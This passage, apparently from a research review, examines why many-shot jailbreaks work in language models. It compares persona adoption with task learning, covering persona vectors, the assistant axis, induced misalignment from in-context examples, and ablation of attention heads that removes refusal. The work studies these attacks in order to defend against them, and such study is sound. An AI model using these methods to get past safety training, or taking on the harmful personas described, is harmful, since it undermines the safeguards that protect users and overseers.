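Bigelow and colleagues tested five personas in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Three were harmful (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism). The other two, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning, are not necessarily harmful, but post-training suppresses them. For each persona, the model saw up to 128 questions about whether it would say a given statement, each answered "Yes" or "No" to match the persona. "Yes" was the matching answer for half the statements, so always agreeing would not produce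 the persona.

The researchers fitted the equation's four constants separately for each model and dataset. They left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the model's probabilities at those strengths. The predictions correlated with the real values at 0.98 in Llama and Qwen and 0.97 in Gemma. Predicted and actual switching points correlated at 0.97 in Llama and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen. This is strong evidence that the effects of examples and steering add up on the log-odds scale, but the fitted data always included the full range of demonstrations, so the test is mainly of interpolation between steering strengths. At large steering strengths the effects stop adding up, and answers drift to chance however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

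The equation also fits harmless cases. When the model had to label the sentiment of financial news with the labels swapped, the correlation was 0.96, although the model needed many more demonstrations. For traits that models already lean towards, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87. Llama-3.1-70B behaved like the smaller models (0.98) but switched after only a few demonstrations.

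One equation fits both harmful and harmless cases, which supports the idea that they follow the same dynamics, but like the shared power law, it doesn't show which parts of the model are responsible. The equation fits sorting news under swapped labels just as well, a task that involves no character, so a good fit doesn't show whether a model adopted a persona or learned a task. The harmful persona tests are also quite different from jailbreaking, because the model only says whether it agrees with statements and never has to fulfil a harmful request.

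A Bayesian account with one fixed speaker also doesn't explain why SafeEnd's refusal exchange worked far better at the end of the prompt than at the start. Under this account, a single refusal could outweigh hundreds of harmful demonstrations, because a character who complies with everything would almost never refuse. But the refusal should count about the same wherever it appears. Explaining the difference would require a speaker whose character can change partway through the text, and the equation has no term for this.

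### Directions that stand for character

If the view is right, the model should have an internal representation of the character it is playing, and harmful demonstrations should change it. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed persona vectors, which are candidates for this representation. They are directions in the residual stream for traits such as "evil". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their method extracts a direction using only a written description of the trait. Researchers can then measure how far the activations point along that direction after the model has read the prompt but before it writes a word.

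That makes persona vectors well suited to many-example prompts, where the reading should rise with each harmful demonstration. The closest existing measurement is the activation drift in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, but its axes separate harmful requests from harmless ones and provide little information about the speaker's character.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) measures an "evil" persona vector during attacks on a model fine-tuned to have an evil character. Successful jailbreaks that matched the character produced much higher readings than plain harmful requests, which failed and produced readings near the baseline. This is a correlation, and the two groups differed in their prompts as well as in whether they succeeded. The model also acquired its character from fine-tuning rather than from examples in its prompt.

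Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how models represent their default assistant character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same questions as themselves and in 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost. They then subtracted the average activation over the roles from the average for the default assistant. The result is a direction that indicates how assistant-like the model currently is.

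They then gave Qwen a role and a harmless question in one turn, and a harmful request in the next. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to the harmful request (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). Distance alone doesn't determine the outcome, since the roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

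In longer conversations, the content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the most recent message. This would help to explain why a refusal exchange works best at the end of a prompt, but it is hard to reconcile with evidence building up over a hundred exchanges. The conversations were open-ended and at most 15 turns long, though, so demonstrations that all show the same behaviour might have a more lasting effect.

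### Adopting a character from harmless facts

Harmful demonstrations show the model the same behaviour that researchers later measure, so copying could always explain the result. A cleaner test gives the model evidence about a character without showing any of the character's harmful behaviour.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B short questions and answers containing harmless facts about Hitler, such as his birthplace and favourite music. With about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, also became less aligned. A second model scored their alignment from 0 to 100, and the average over five such questions fell from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the drop was smaller, from 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 took on the identity almost as readily, but its alignment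 score fell only to 70–80.

They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same facts and tried to undo the effect with ordinary assistant answers in the prompt. These answers recovered 68 per cent of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14 per cent after five. We would expect this if training sets the prior and the prompt supplies evidence against it.

The method produced essentially no change of character with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, even with 90 facts. Yet Betley, Cocola and colleagues found in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* that a model fine-tuned on outdated bird names behaved as if it were living in the 19th century. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can bring out only a character that the training text already describes well, and that city names or dishes don't point to one.

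Results for other figures agree with this explanation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested 15 historical personas on Llama 3.3 70B. Given 32 facts, the model identified as the intended person 50.4 per cent of the time on average, with rates of 80 to 100 per cent for famous figures and zero for obscure ones. In a follow-up with nine personas and thirteen models, Kim, Berczi and Ududec found that models adopted the persona more than 50 per cent of the time within 3 to 10 facts. Models that took on harmless personas gave almost no misaligned answers, while those that took on harmful ones gave misaligned answers up to 80 per cent of the time. The format was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the content of the character.

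Less direct cues may also draw out a persona. Feng and Radmard (2025) report in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* that models can infer a past persona from nonsensical yes-or-no exchanges and act on it when they answer safety questions. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues report that Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen models gave misaligned replies to harmless, unrelated questions after being shown narrow examples. Those replies are hard to explain if the models only learned a narrow task from the prompt.

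How deep such a character goes is a separate question. Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to tell true statements from false ones. Facts in the prompt made Llama speak as the historical figure but barely changed which statements the probes classified as true. The probes did detect a small shift towards false beliefs the figure would have held, such as the existence of the aether. In Llama, facts drawn at random from the other fourteen personas produced a shift about three-quarters as large, so much of the effect didn't depend on a single coherent character. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the figure's own facts produced the shift.

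A reader of *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a post by Berczi and colleagues, tried something similar and found that Llama often described the person in the examples instead of taking on his persona. The researchers replied that they had seen this too, and that persona induction by examples "is largely role-play". They think the model still takes on the character's behaviour but may be aware that it is acting.

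Adopting a persona helps explain jailbreaking only if the model takes on the character's willingness to do harm along with its name. In *Personascope*, a set of 30 tests for how fully a model adopts a persona, Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 facts about the fictional villain Voldemort. The model introduced itself as Voldemort, then politely declined to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. A model can therefore adopt a villain's identity and keep the assistant's refusals. When a system prompt or fine-tuning replaced the facts, GPT-4.1 answered in character. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely took on the persona from examples. Harmful demonstrations might succeed because they show compliance itself, in which case the character would explain less of their success than the examples of compliance do.

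### Does the persona do any work?

Saying that a model adopts a compliant persona whenever it answers harmful requests may describe its behaviour without explaining it. For the persona to explain compliance, harmful demonstrations must change an internal representation of character, and changing that representation alone must change whether the model complies.

Bigelow and colleagues' results partly support this view. Adding a vector for psychopathy shifts the learning curve just as extra demonstrations would, so the vector affects the same answers. But the demonstrations could produce those answers through a different mechanism. In an exploratory test, vectors computed from prompts with several demonstrations steered the model more weakly than vectors computed from a single question, after the researchers scaled them to the same length. This is surprising if demonstrations simply push the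 model further along one fixed direction, and the researchers have no explanation for it.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows that adding a vector to a model's activations can be enough to produce broad misbehaviour. The vectors come from the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original, so they reflect what training can add to the activations. The paper does not establish whether a prompt can do the same.

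The best causal evidence comes from Lu and colleagues. They used jailbreaks that instruct the model to play a harmful character, which succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time. During the attacks, they kept the activation $h$ from falling below a typical level $\tau$ on the assistant axis $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

If the activation is above $\tau$, nothing changes. Otherwise the formula adds just enough of $v$ to raise it to $\tau$. Applying this to several layers in Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without hurting performance on four tests of ability. In a related experiment, steering the models towards the assistant also made harmful replies rarer. The models usually engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, and refusals rose only slightly in some models, so the axis does more than switch refusal on. These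 results answer the objection for attacks that assign a role. To answer it for harmful demonstrations, the same intervention would have to lower compliance with a prompt that assigns no role.

Even then, the persona direction might work partly because it contains some of the refusal direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness, and measured how often simple jailbreaks succeeded. Success rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50, depending on the trait. In five of the six models, the vector's overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85 per cent of the differences between traits under one attack. The meaning of a trait poorly predicted its effect on jailbreaks. For instance, steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them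 less successful.

Li and colleagues then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. This shrank steering's effect on attack success by only 15 to 25 per cent in most models. So overlap with refusal predicts which traits weaken safety, but the measured refusal direction accounts for only a small part of the effect. They suggest that the rest comes from other refusal directions, or from later layers that rebuild the signal. The result is also consistent with a change of character that acts separately from refusal.

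## What behavioural tests show: a task learned or a persona adopted

A model that has learned the task "answer the request" and a model that has adopted a compliant persona may give the same reply to a harmful request. Researchers can try to tell them apart by changing the demonstrations and measuring how the replies change. They can mix in harmless demonstrations, take the demonstrations from a different topic than the final request, or present the same text as something other than the assistant's replies.

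### What each reading predicts

If demonstrations teach a task, their predicted effect depends on which task the model learns. The broadest candidate is "always comply". Every demonstration shows an assistant complying, so harmless ones should raise harmful compliance as much as harmful ones do, whatever their topic. A narrower candidate is "answer harmful requests". A chat model already answers harmless requests, so harmless demonstrations would add no information and shouldn't raise harmful compliance. The task could also be limited to one topic, in which case the effect shouldn't carry over to other topics.

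The persona reading is less definite. Suppose the model is weighing an ordinary assistant $a$ against a compliant character $c$. In the simplest Bayesian version, without the discount that Bigelow and colleagues added to fit real models, the log-odds after $N_h$ harmful and $N_b$ harmless demonstrations are

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(a\mid x)} = b + N_h\,\ell_h + N_b\,\ell_b$$

Here $b$ is the prior. The weight of each harmful demonstration, $\ell_h$, is the log of how much more likely $c$ is than $a$ to give the reply shown, and $\ell_b$ is the same quantity for a harmless demonstration. If $c$ answers harmless requests just as the assistant does, $\ell_b$ is zero and harmless demonstrations have no effect. If $c$ is instead a malicious character who would answer one harmless request in 20 badly, each good answer has $\ell_b = \log 0.95$, and 31 of them cut the odds of $c$ to about a fifth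 of their earlier value. So under the persona reading, harmless demonstrations can have no effect or reduce harmful compliance, depending on the character.

If harmful demonstrations lead the model to adopt a persona, varied demonstrations should transfer to new topics better than narrow ones. The same text presented as a document should have little effect, because someone else's words are poor evidence about the assistant. If the model instead learns a task, the document should also have little effect, because it contains no pattern of requests and replies to continue. Presenting the text as a document is therefore a better test of whether harmful text in the prompt is enough on its own to change a model's behaviour than of which explanation is right.

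### Mixing harmless and harmful demonstrations

Dai and Patel ran the most direct test of harmless demonstrations. They collected 1,492 harmful requests and generated a compliant reply to each with a version of GPT-OSS-20B altered to stop refusing. For the harmless demonstrations, they mainly used ordinary chat requests. They also tried harmless questions that sound unsafe, and harmless rewrites of the harmful requests that kept the sentence structure, such as a request for steps to build a computer.

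The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns in a conversation, and the final turn was one of 1,404 harmful requests from three benchmarks. The experiment ran each request twice, with different demonstrations. A separate model judged whether each reply was a refusal. "Compliance" here means any reply not judged a refusal, including a vague or useless one.

They compared three hypotheses:

- Only the total number of compliant demonstrations matters, whether harmful or not.
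- Only the number of harmful ones matters.
- Both numbers matter, in different ways.

Dai and Patel tested the total-count hypothesis by fixing the total number of demonstrations, at values from 4 to 128, and varying the harmful share from none to all. If only the total mattered, compliance would not change with the harmful share. In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were highly significant at every total. In GPT-OSS-20B the differences were small, but they were also significant with 32 or more demonstrations. Dai and Patel therefore reject the hypothesis for all four models.

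The rejection is weaker for GPT-OSS-20B than for the other three models. When the harmless demonstrations were rewrites of the harmful requests, the harmful share made no significant difference to GPT-OSS-20B at any total number of demonstrations. Demonstrations of either kind barely affect this model, so there is little effect to compare. In the other three models, the result held with the rewrites too, so neither the length nor the wording of the demonstrations explains it.

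Next they fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones, and fitted

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{comply}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(N_h+1) + \beta_2\log(N_b+1)$$

$\beta_2$ is zero if only harmful demonstrations matter, negative if harmless demonstrations lower harmful compliance, and positive if they raise it. Under this formula, adding 31 harmless demonstrations multiplies the odds of compliance by $32^{\beta_2}$.

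| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | $\beta_2$ | Odds multiplied by, after 31 harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 |

Harmless demonstrations roughly halve the odds of harmful compliance in Llama and Gemma. In OLMo, the data are consistent with only harmful demonstrations having an effect. The increase in GPT-OSS-20B is small, and its statistical significance (p = 0.011) is doubtful because the test treats about 42,000 replies as independent when they are repeated answers to the same 1,404 requests.

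The harmful demonstrations' distance from the final request cannot explain the drop. Harmless demonstrations came first by default, so adding more did not move the harmful ones further from the request.

With 64 demonstrations, a quarter of them harmful, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with none. A model that had learned to always comply would not become more cautious after 64 examples of compliance, and neither would a model that responded only to the 16 harmful ones.

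### Why harmless demonstrations might lower compliance

Dai and Patel suggest that harmless demonstrations strengthen the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant, even when they have nothing to do with safety. Some work on the assistant axis fits this. Lu and colleagues found that requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and how-to guides kept models near the assistant end of the axis. Models drifted away from it when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature, shared emotional troubles or asked for writing in a particular voice. Most ordinary chat requests are like those in the first group, but many harmful requests are too. The form of the request alone therefore wouldn't explain why harmless and harmful demonstrations have opposite effects.

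Ordinary in-context learning can produce the same drop without any persona. In the toy model that Anil and colleagues used to explain their power law, an attention head writes the average of what it reads from each demonstration. If harmful demonstrations contribute $v_h$ and harmless ones $v_b$, the head writes

$$h = \frac{N_h v_h + N_b v_b}{N_h + N_b}$$

With 16 harmful demonstrations alone, $h$ equals $v_h$. Adding 48 harmless ones reduces the weight on $v_h$ to a quarter, so compliance falls if $v_b$ does little to encourage harmful replies. The drop is therefore evidence against the model having learned to "always comply", but it does not favour a persona over a more specific learned task.

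Neither account predicts how much the order of the demonstrations matters. Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in five ways. Compliance was lowest when harmless demonstrations came between the harmful ones and the final request, and highest when the harmful ones came last. The gap was about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, while GPT-OSS-20B showed none. Compliance was almost the same whether the harmful demonstrations came at the start or in the middle, as long as harmless ones followed.

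As with SafeEnd's refusal exchange, either account would need the extra assumption that recent text has more influence. The persona account could draw on Lu and colleagues' finding about the influence of the latest message. In the learned-task account, the attention head could put more weight on nearby demonstrations.

### The effect of training stages

Dai and Patel tested published versions of OLMo from several stages of training to see when this behaviour appears. After supervised fine-tuning, harmless demonstrations raised harmful compliance ($\beta_2 = +0.092$, so 31 of them multiply the odds by about 1.4). The effect disappeared after the next stage, preference optimisation with DPO ($\beta_2 = -0.011$, not significant). A final stage of reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall, but harmless demonstrations still had no effect ($-0.012$).

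So the same model can shift from something like "always comply" towards a rule in which only harmful demonstrations count. Dai and Patel interpret the earlier behaviour as a sign that the model's safety responses were still entangled with its general cooperativeness. They leave open whether preference optimisation separated the two inside the model or only changed the output.

This is modest evidence that training can separate these effects, since one stage stopped harmless demonstrations from affecting how the model responded to harmful requests. It doesn't test the separation that developers want, because harmful demonstrations still worked afterwards and the experiment didn't measure whether the model's ability to learn ordinary tasks from examples had changed. It also covers only one family of models, as few developers release intermediate versions.

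### Copying the format and still refusing

The demonstrations can teach a model more than one thing at a time. Llama kept the demonstrated "Answer:" in most of its refusals and copied a cheerful offer to help in 51.5 per cent of them, so it often offered to help and then declined.

Llama adopted "Answer:" in 86 to 92 per cent of replies whether a quarter, half or three-quarters of the 64 demonstrations were harmful. Compared with a prompt without demonstrations, its compliance was 10.5 points lower when a quarter were harmful, 7.0 points higher when half were, and 17.0 points higher when three-quarters were. Its use of the format and its compliance therefore depend on different features of the prompt.

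However, they are not fully independent. Demonstrations that opened with the cheerful offer raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel speculate that the phrase may trigger some form of detection in Gemma, or disrupt how it normally words a compliant reply.

Their view that refusal in Gemma overrides the demonstrated format rests mainly on the cheerful offer, which Gemma often used when it complied and almost never when it refused. The "Answer:" format adds little evidence, because Gemma used it in only 0.3 to 2.9 per cent of all replies. An offer to help contradicts a refusal, so Gemma may have dropped the offer to stay consistent. Llama's contradictory refusals show that models don't always do this, but a neutral opening that Gemma readily copies when it complies would be a cleaner test.

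### Demonstrations from other topics

Anil and colleagues tested whether harmful demonstrations work when none of them shares a topic with the final request. They gave Claude 2.0 requests about deception. Demonstrations about deception succeeded on 72.7 per cent of requests when the prompt contained 205 of them. A mix of demonstrations from all the other categories worked about as well, but demonstrations about discrimination alone failed.

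If the model had learned "always comply", examples of compliance about discrimination should have been enough, and if it had learned a task limited to the topics shown, the varied set should have failed too. The result matches neither prediction, but it fits both a general task of answering harmful requests and a character who would answer them. Varied examples support either conclusion better than narrow ones do.

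In the appendix, Anil and colleagues repeated the varied test for all four of their misuse categories, each time leaving the final request's category out of the demonstrations. The attack became less effective on most categories, although it still improved steadily as they added demonstrations. In a separate replication on HarmBench, demonstrations from the same category as the request helped the attack, especially when there were few of them. So part of the demonstrations' effect is specific to their topic and part is general.

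The failure of narrow demonstrations is less well supported, because the paper reports that condition for only one pair of topics. The appendix's sample reply about discrimination is also an argument in continuous prose, while the sample replies in the other three categories are numbered steps. If those samples are typical, the narrow demonstrations differed from the target in the kind of answer as well as in topic. They would then have given less help to a model that was learning what a reply should look like.

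Kim and colleagues disagree on both points. They report that in several Llama and Qwen models, topic variety mattered little and harmless examples weakened refusal about as much as harmful ones. Their main tests included an instruction that itself encouraged misbehaviour, which may explain why their conclusions about Llama-3.1-8B are the opposite of Dai and Patel's. Tests of whether a model learns a rule from demonstrations should therefore use prompts that don't already state the rule.

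### The same advice as a reply or as a document

A prompt full of harmful demonstrations exposes a model to harmful text and also presents that text as behaviour to continue. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated these two influences. They tested whether a few pieces of bad advice would make a model give misaligned answers to unrelated, harmless questions, an effect Afonin and colleagues had already reported. They did not measure jailbreaking.

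The experiment used either eight pieces of risky financial advice or eight pieces of advice on extreme sports. In one version, the prompt presented the advice as examples, each with a user's question and a response, and ended with an empty response for the model to fill in. In the other, the same advice appeared word for word as documents to consult, without the questions. The model then answered one of 64 questions. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment.

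Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6 per cent of the time with examples of financial advice and 32.3 per cent with examples of sports advice. With documents, the rates were 0.6 and 0.8 per cent. The gap appeared in all ten sets of advice that the researchers drew for each topic. It hardly shrank when they kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. Human annotators who didn't know which version had produced each answer found a similar gap.

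One question concerned loneliness after moving abroad. After the examples, the model advised cutting off friends and family at home, whereas after the documents it suggested learning a few phrases of the language and building new connections. Learning only to give reckless financial tips would not explain the advice to cut people off, so the examples must have taught the model something broader.

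Liu and colleagues then varied the framing step by step, using a single set of financial advice.

| How the prompt presents the eight pieces of advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Examples of questions and responses | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Questions and responses labelled as bad examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and responses labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
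| The same log, with an instruction to continue in the same manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue in the same manner | 68.0% |

Neither a question-and-response layout nor harmful content is therefore enough to produce misaligned answers. The advice has to appear as behaviour that the model should continue. The instruction alone isn't enough either, because no answers were misaligned when the researchers kept it but replaced the harmful advice with safe advice of the same length. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that simply follows instructions would be expected to respond this way, since it would continue whichever behaviour it was shown.

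### Whose behaviour is it?

If the examples lead the model to adopt a persona, the assistant's own earlier replies should be the strongest evidence about its character. Liu and colleagues tested this by putting the advice either into genuine assistant turns in a conversation or into the output of a tool the assistant had called. Without an instruction to continue, Gemini and Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 0 to 4.8 per cent of the time in both cases. On the same 35 questions, Gemini gave misaligned answers 53 to 68 per cent of the time when the examples were written out inside a single message.

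Gemini behaved far less recklessly after eight reckless replies in the assistant's own chat turns than after eight in a block of text that ended with an empty response. This does not fit easily with a simple version of the persona reading. Perhaps post-training makes models robust to their own earlier mistakes in real turns, but this robustness does not carry over to the block of text because it looks like a document to complete. Dai and Patel found that harmful demonstrations in real turns raise compliance, but they used different models, more demonstrations and harmful final requests.

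With the instruction to continue, the two models parted ways.

| Model | Topic | Advice in assistant turns | Advice in tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Finance | 52.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sports | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 35.2% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | Sports | 19.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini continued the behaviour wherever it came from, while Grok continued it when it appeared as the assistant's own but almost never when it came from a tool. Grok's result is the best behavioural support here for inference about role, because the advice, its order and the instruction were the same in both cases. A tendency to follow the instruction is enough to explain Gemini's results. A later human check found that the judge model missed some misaligned answers in these conditions, so the rates are probably too low, but it confirmed the difference between the two models.

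Describing a persona can also produce misaligned answers without any examples. When the prompt described a misaligned persona and contained no advice, Gemini gave misaligned answers 68.8 per cent of the time in the finance version and 42.2 per cent in the sports version. It gave none when the prompt described a safe persona. The examples and the description may therefore put the model in the same state, although similar rates of misaligned answers don't establish this.

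### How far the framing effect reaches

Grok 4.1 had a gap between examples and documents of 10.9 points with financial advice and 12.5 with false beliefs, both smaller than Gemini's. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 6.2 points with false beliefs and almost none with financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either condition, but they had only a short screening test with 32 answers per condition, so their true rates could be as high as about 10 per cent. A sweep of open-weight Qwen and Mistral models found no consistent gap, even with 128 examples, and most of those models refused or became incoherent.

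More examples also did not strengthen the effect. In Gemini, two pieces of financial advice produced misaligned answers 40.6 per cent of the time, while 64 did so 7.8 per cent of the time, as refusals became more common. In many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, harmful compliance grows with the number of demonstrations according to a power law. Liu and colleagues used one set of examples for this comparison, so the decline could be due to the number of examples, their length or the particular examples used. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat the broad misalignment they measured and many-shot jailbreaking as the same phenomenon.

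### Why the outputs don't locate a mechanism

Learning a task and adopting a persona may not use separate mechanisms. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) treats a persona as one kind of hidden task, and the statements the persona would make as samples from that task. The researchers compute a task vector for each persona by averaging the model's internal state over prompts that contain 128 of the persona's statements. They then track this state as a new prompt accumulates statements, to see whether it moves towards the right vector.

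In this framework, adopting a persona is a case of learning a task from examples. The behavioural difference between the two readings would then be how many other behaviours change along with the one demonstrated. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions suggest that many change, while Llama's copying of a format while refusing suggests that few do. Either pattern could arise from the same attention heads or from different ones.

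Liu and colleagues looked for a mechanism behind the behaviour in GPT-OSS-20B. They found a direction in the model's activations that responds specifically to harmful advice presented as behaviour to continue, beyond the separate effects of the content and the instruction. The direction generalised to new financial prompts and to sports advice, and it was nearly at right angles to a direction for harmful content alone.

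But changing the activations along this direction did not control the behaviour. Without intervention, 20.3 per cent of answers to the relevant prompts were misaligned. Pushing against the direction with increasing strength gave 12.5, 12.5 and 18.8 per cent, while pushing against random directions gave between 6 and 22 per cent. Pushing along the direction lowered the rate to 9.4 per cent, although the rate should have risen if the direction caused misalignment. The direction correlates with the condition that produces misaligned answers, but Liu and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence of a causal role.

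## Whether the same attention heads serve learning from examples and refusal

Anil and colleagues warned that protecting a model against many-shot jailbreaking might damage ordinary in-context learning if the two share circuits. Attention heads are the natural place to look for shared circuits because they are the only part of a transformer that can carry information from a demonstration to the reply. Researchers have identified the heads that support refusal and the heads that support learning from examples, but almost always in separate studies with different prompts. The results are hard to compare because the heads identified for either behavior also depend on how researchers measured them.

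### How researchers find safety heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, searched Llama-2-7B-Chat, an early Meta chat model with 32 layers of 32 heads. They gave it a harmful request, ablated one head, and measured how much the model's prediction of the next token changed. The score of head $h$ on request $q$ is

$$\mathrm{Ships}(q,h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(q;\theta)\,\|\,p(q;\theta\setminus h)\big)$$

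where $p(q;\theta)$ is the intact model's distribution over next tokens, $p(q;\theta\setminus h)$ is the distribution with the head ablated, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second is from the first. The score registers any change, including one that merely garbles the text. Zhou and colleagues argue that a safety-trained model refuses so consistently that a change is most likely a move towards answering, and they checked this by generating replies.

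They ablated heads in two ways. The first makes a head attend equally to every token so far, so it still writes to the residual stream, but only an average over those tokens. The second leaves the head's attention unchanged and scales its output to nearly zero.

When the researchers flattened the highest-scoring head for each request, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 64 per cent of harmful requests, up from 4 per cent, averaged over three benchmarks. In Vicuna 7B, another chat model built on Llama 2 7B, the share rose from 27 to 55 per cent. The researchers counted a reply as an answer if it contained no refusal phrase and was neither very short nor repetitive.

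To find heads that matter across a whole set of harmful requests, they also extracted the main directions of the model's final activations on all the requests and measured how far ablating each head rotated those directions. They then built a group of heads, adding at each step the one that rotated the directions most. Ablating three heads, which hold about 0.018 per cent of the model's parameters, was enough to make the model answer about 72 per cent of the requests. Ablating larger groups worked less well because the model began to produce nonsense. Most of the 1,024 heads hardly mattered on their own, and the most important was head 26 in layer 2.

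The results depended heavily on the ablation method. When Zhou and colleagues selected heads across a whole benchmark, the share of requests the model answered rose by an average of 63 to 68 percentage points if they flattened the heads, but by only 0 to 2 points if they shrank the heads' output. The top ten heads under the two methods barely overlapped. The best-known safety heads in this model therefore hardly meet the usual definition of a safety head, because removing their output does little. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads extract important information from the prompt, and that redundancy elsewhere in the model can hide the loss of a head's output. Flattened heads may also disrupt later layers by sending them signals unlike any they received in training.

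Zhou and colleagues put the attention weights of the base model, which has had no safety training, into the chat model, and the chat model stayed nearly as safe as before. This suggests that the heads safety relies on exist before post-training. Davidson and colleagues found that heads that respond to examples also exist before post-training, so post-training may build refusal on attention heads that already have other functions.

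Zhou and colleagues also found that ablating safety heads only slightly lowered the model's scores on five standard tests, including common-sense and science questions. They take this as evidence that the heads are mainly responsible for safety. But all five tests were zero-shot, meaning that the prompts contained no examples, so they could not show whether the heads also help the model learn from them.

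Other studies choose heads by how much they contribute to a refusal signal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) uses the refusal direction to choose which heads to ablate, and also finds that safety depends on a few heads. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues project each component's output onto the vocabulary and measure how much more it promotes a refusal word than an affirmative one. In five models, they found that jailbreaks strengthened the components that promote affirmative words and weakened those that promote refusal. Their score is similar to the one Yang and colleagues used for task learning heads, which also measures how strongly a head favours one word over another. A head could score highly on both because it favours whichever opening word the prompt suggests.

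### Why layer numbers mislead

In twelve models, including the base version of Llama 2 7B, Yin and Steinhardt found most induction heads in the early-middle layers and function-vector heads slightly deeper. By comparison, a safety head in layer 2 looks like part of an earlier, separate stage of processing.

Other studies of the same chat model give different results. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, the heads that mattered most for a jailbreak were mainly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* found that most of the heads that become inactive under attack were in the first four layers. All three studies used the same model, so the difference must come from their methods. Disturbing an early head changes the input to every later layer, so it has a large effect on the output even if later heads determine whether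 the model refuses. Comparing a refused prompt with a successful attack will instead tend to identify heads that respond to whatever the attack adds.

Differences between models also make it hard to compare the depth of heads. Layer 14 is halfway through GPT-J, which has 28 layers, but less than a third of the way through GPT-2 XL, which has 48. Dividing by the number of layers doesn't fully correct for this, since models of equal depth can do the same thing at different layers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found that wrong examples in a prompt begin to push Llama 2 7B toward wrong answers at layers 13 to 17, and Pythia 6.9B at layer 9, though both have 32 layers. A fair comparison of depth would score safety, induction and function-vector heads in one model with one kind of ablation.

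### Heads that copy wrong labels

Halawi and colleagues also ran the closest existing test of bad examples against good ones, though the bad examples were mislabelled, not harmful in the sense of a jailbreak. The examples came from 14 text classification datasets. In the bad ones, each class consistently carried another class's label, so every positive review might be labelled "negative". A model given up to 40 such examples tends to copy the mistake. Averaged over the datasets, GPT-J scored 65.5 per cent with correct labels and 37.4 per cent with wrong ones.

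To find where correct and wrong examples start to affect the model differently, the researchers converted the residual stream after each layer directly into a prediction. In GPT-J, both kinds of examples led to similar accuracy until about layers 13 and 14. After that, accuracy kept improving with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. The researchers then removed parts of the model after layer 16.

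| Removed from GPT-J after layer 16 | Accuracy, wrong labels | Accuracy, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Feed-forward blocks | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Whole layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |

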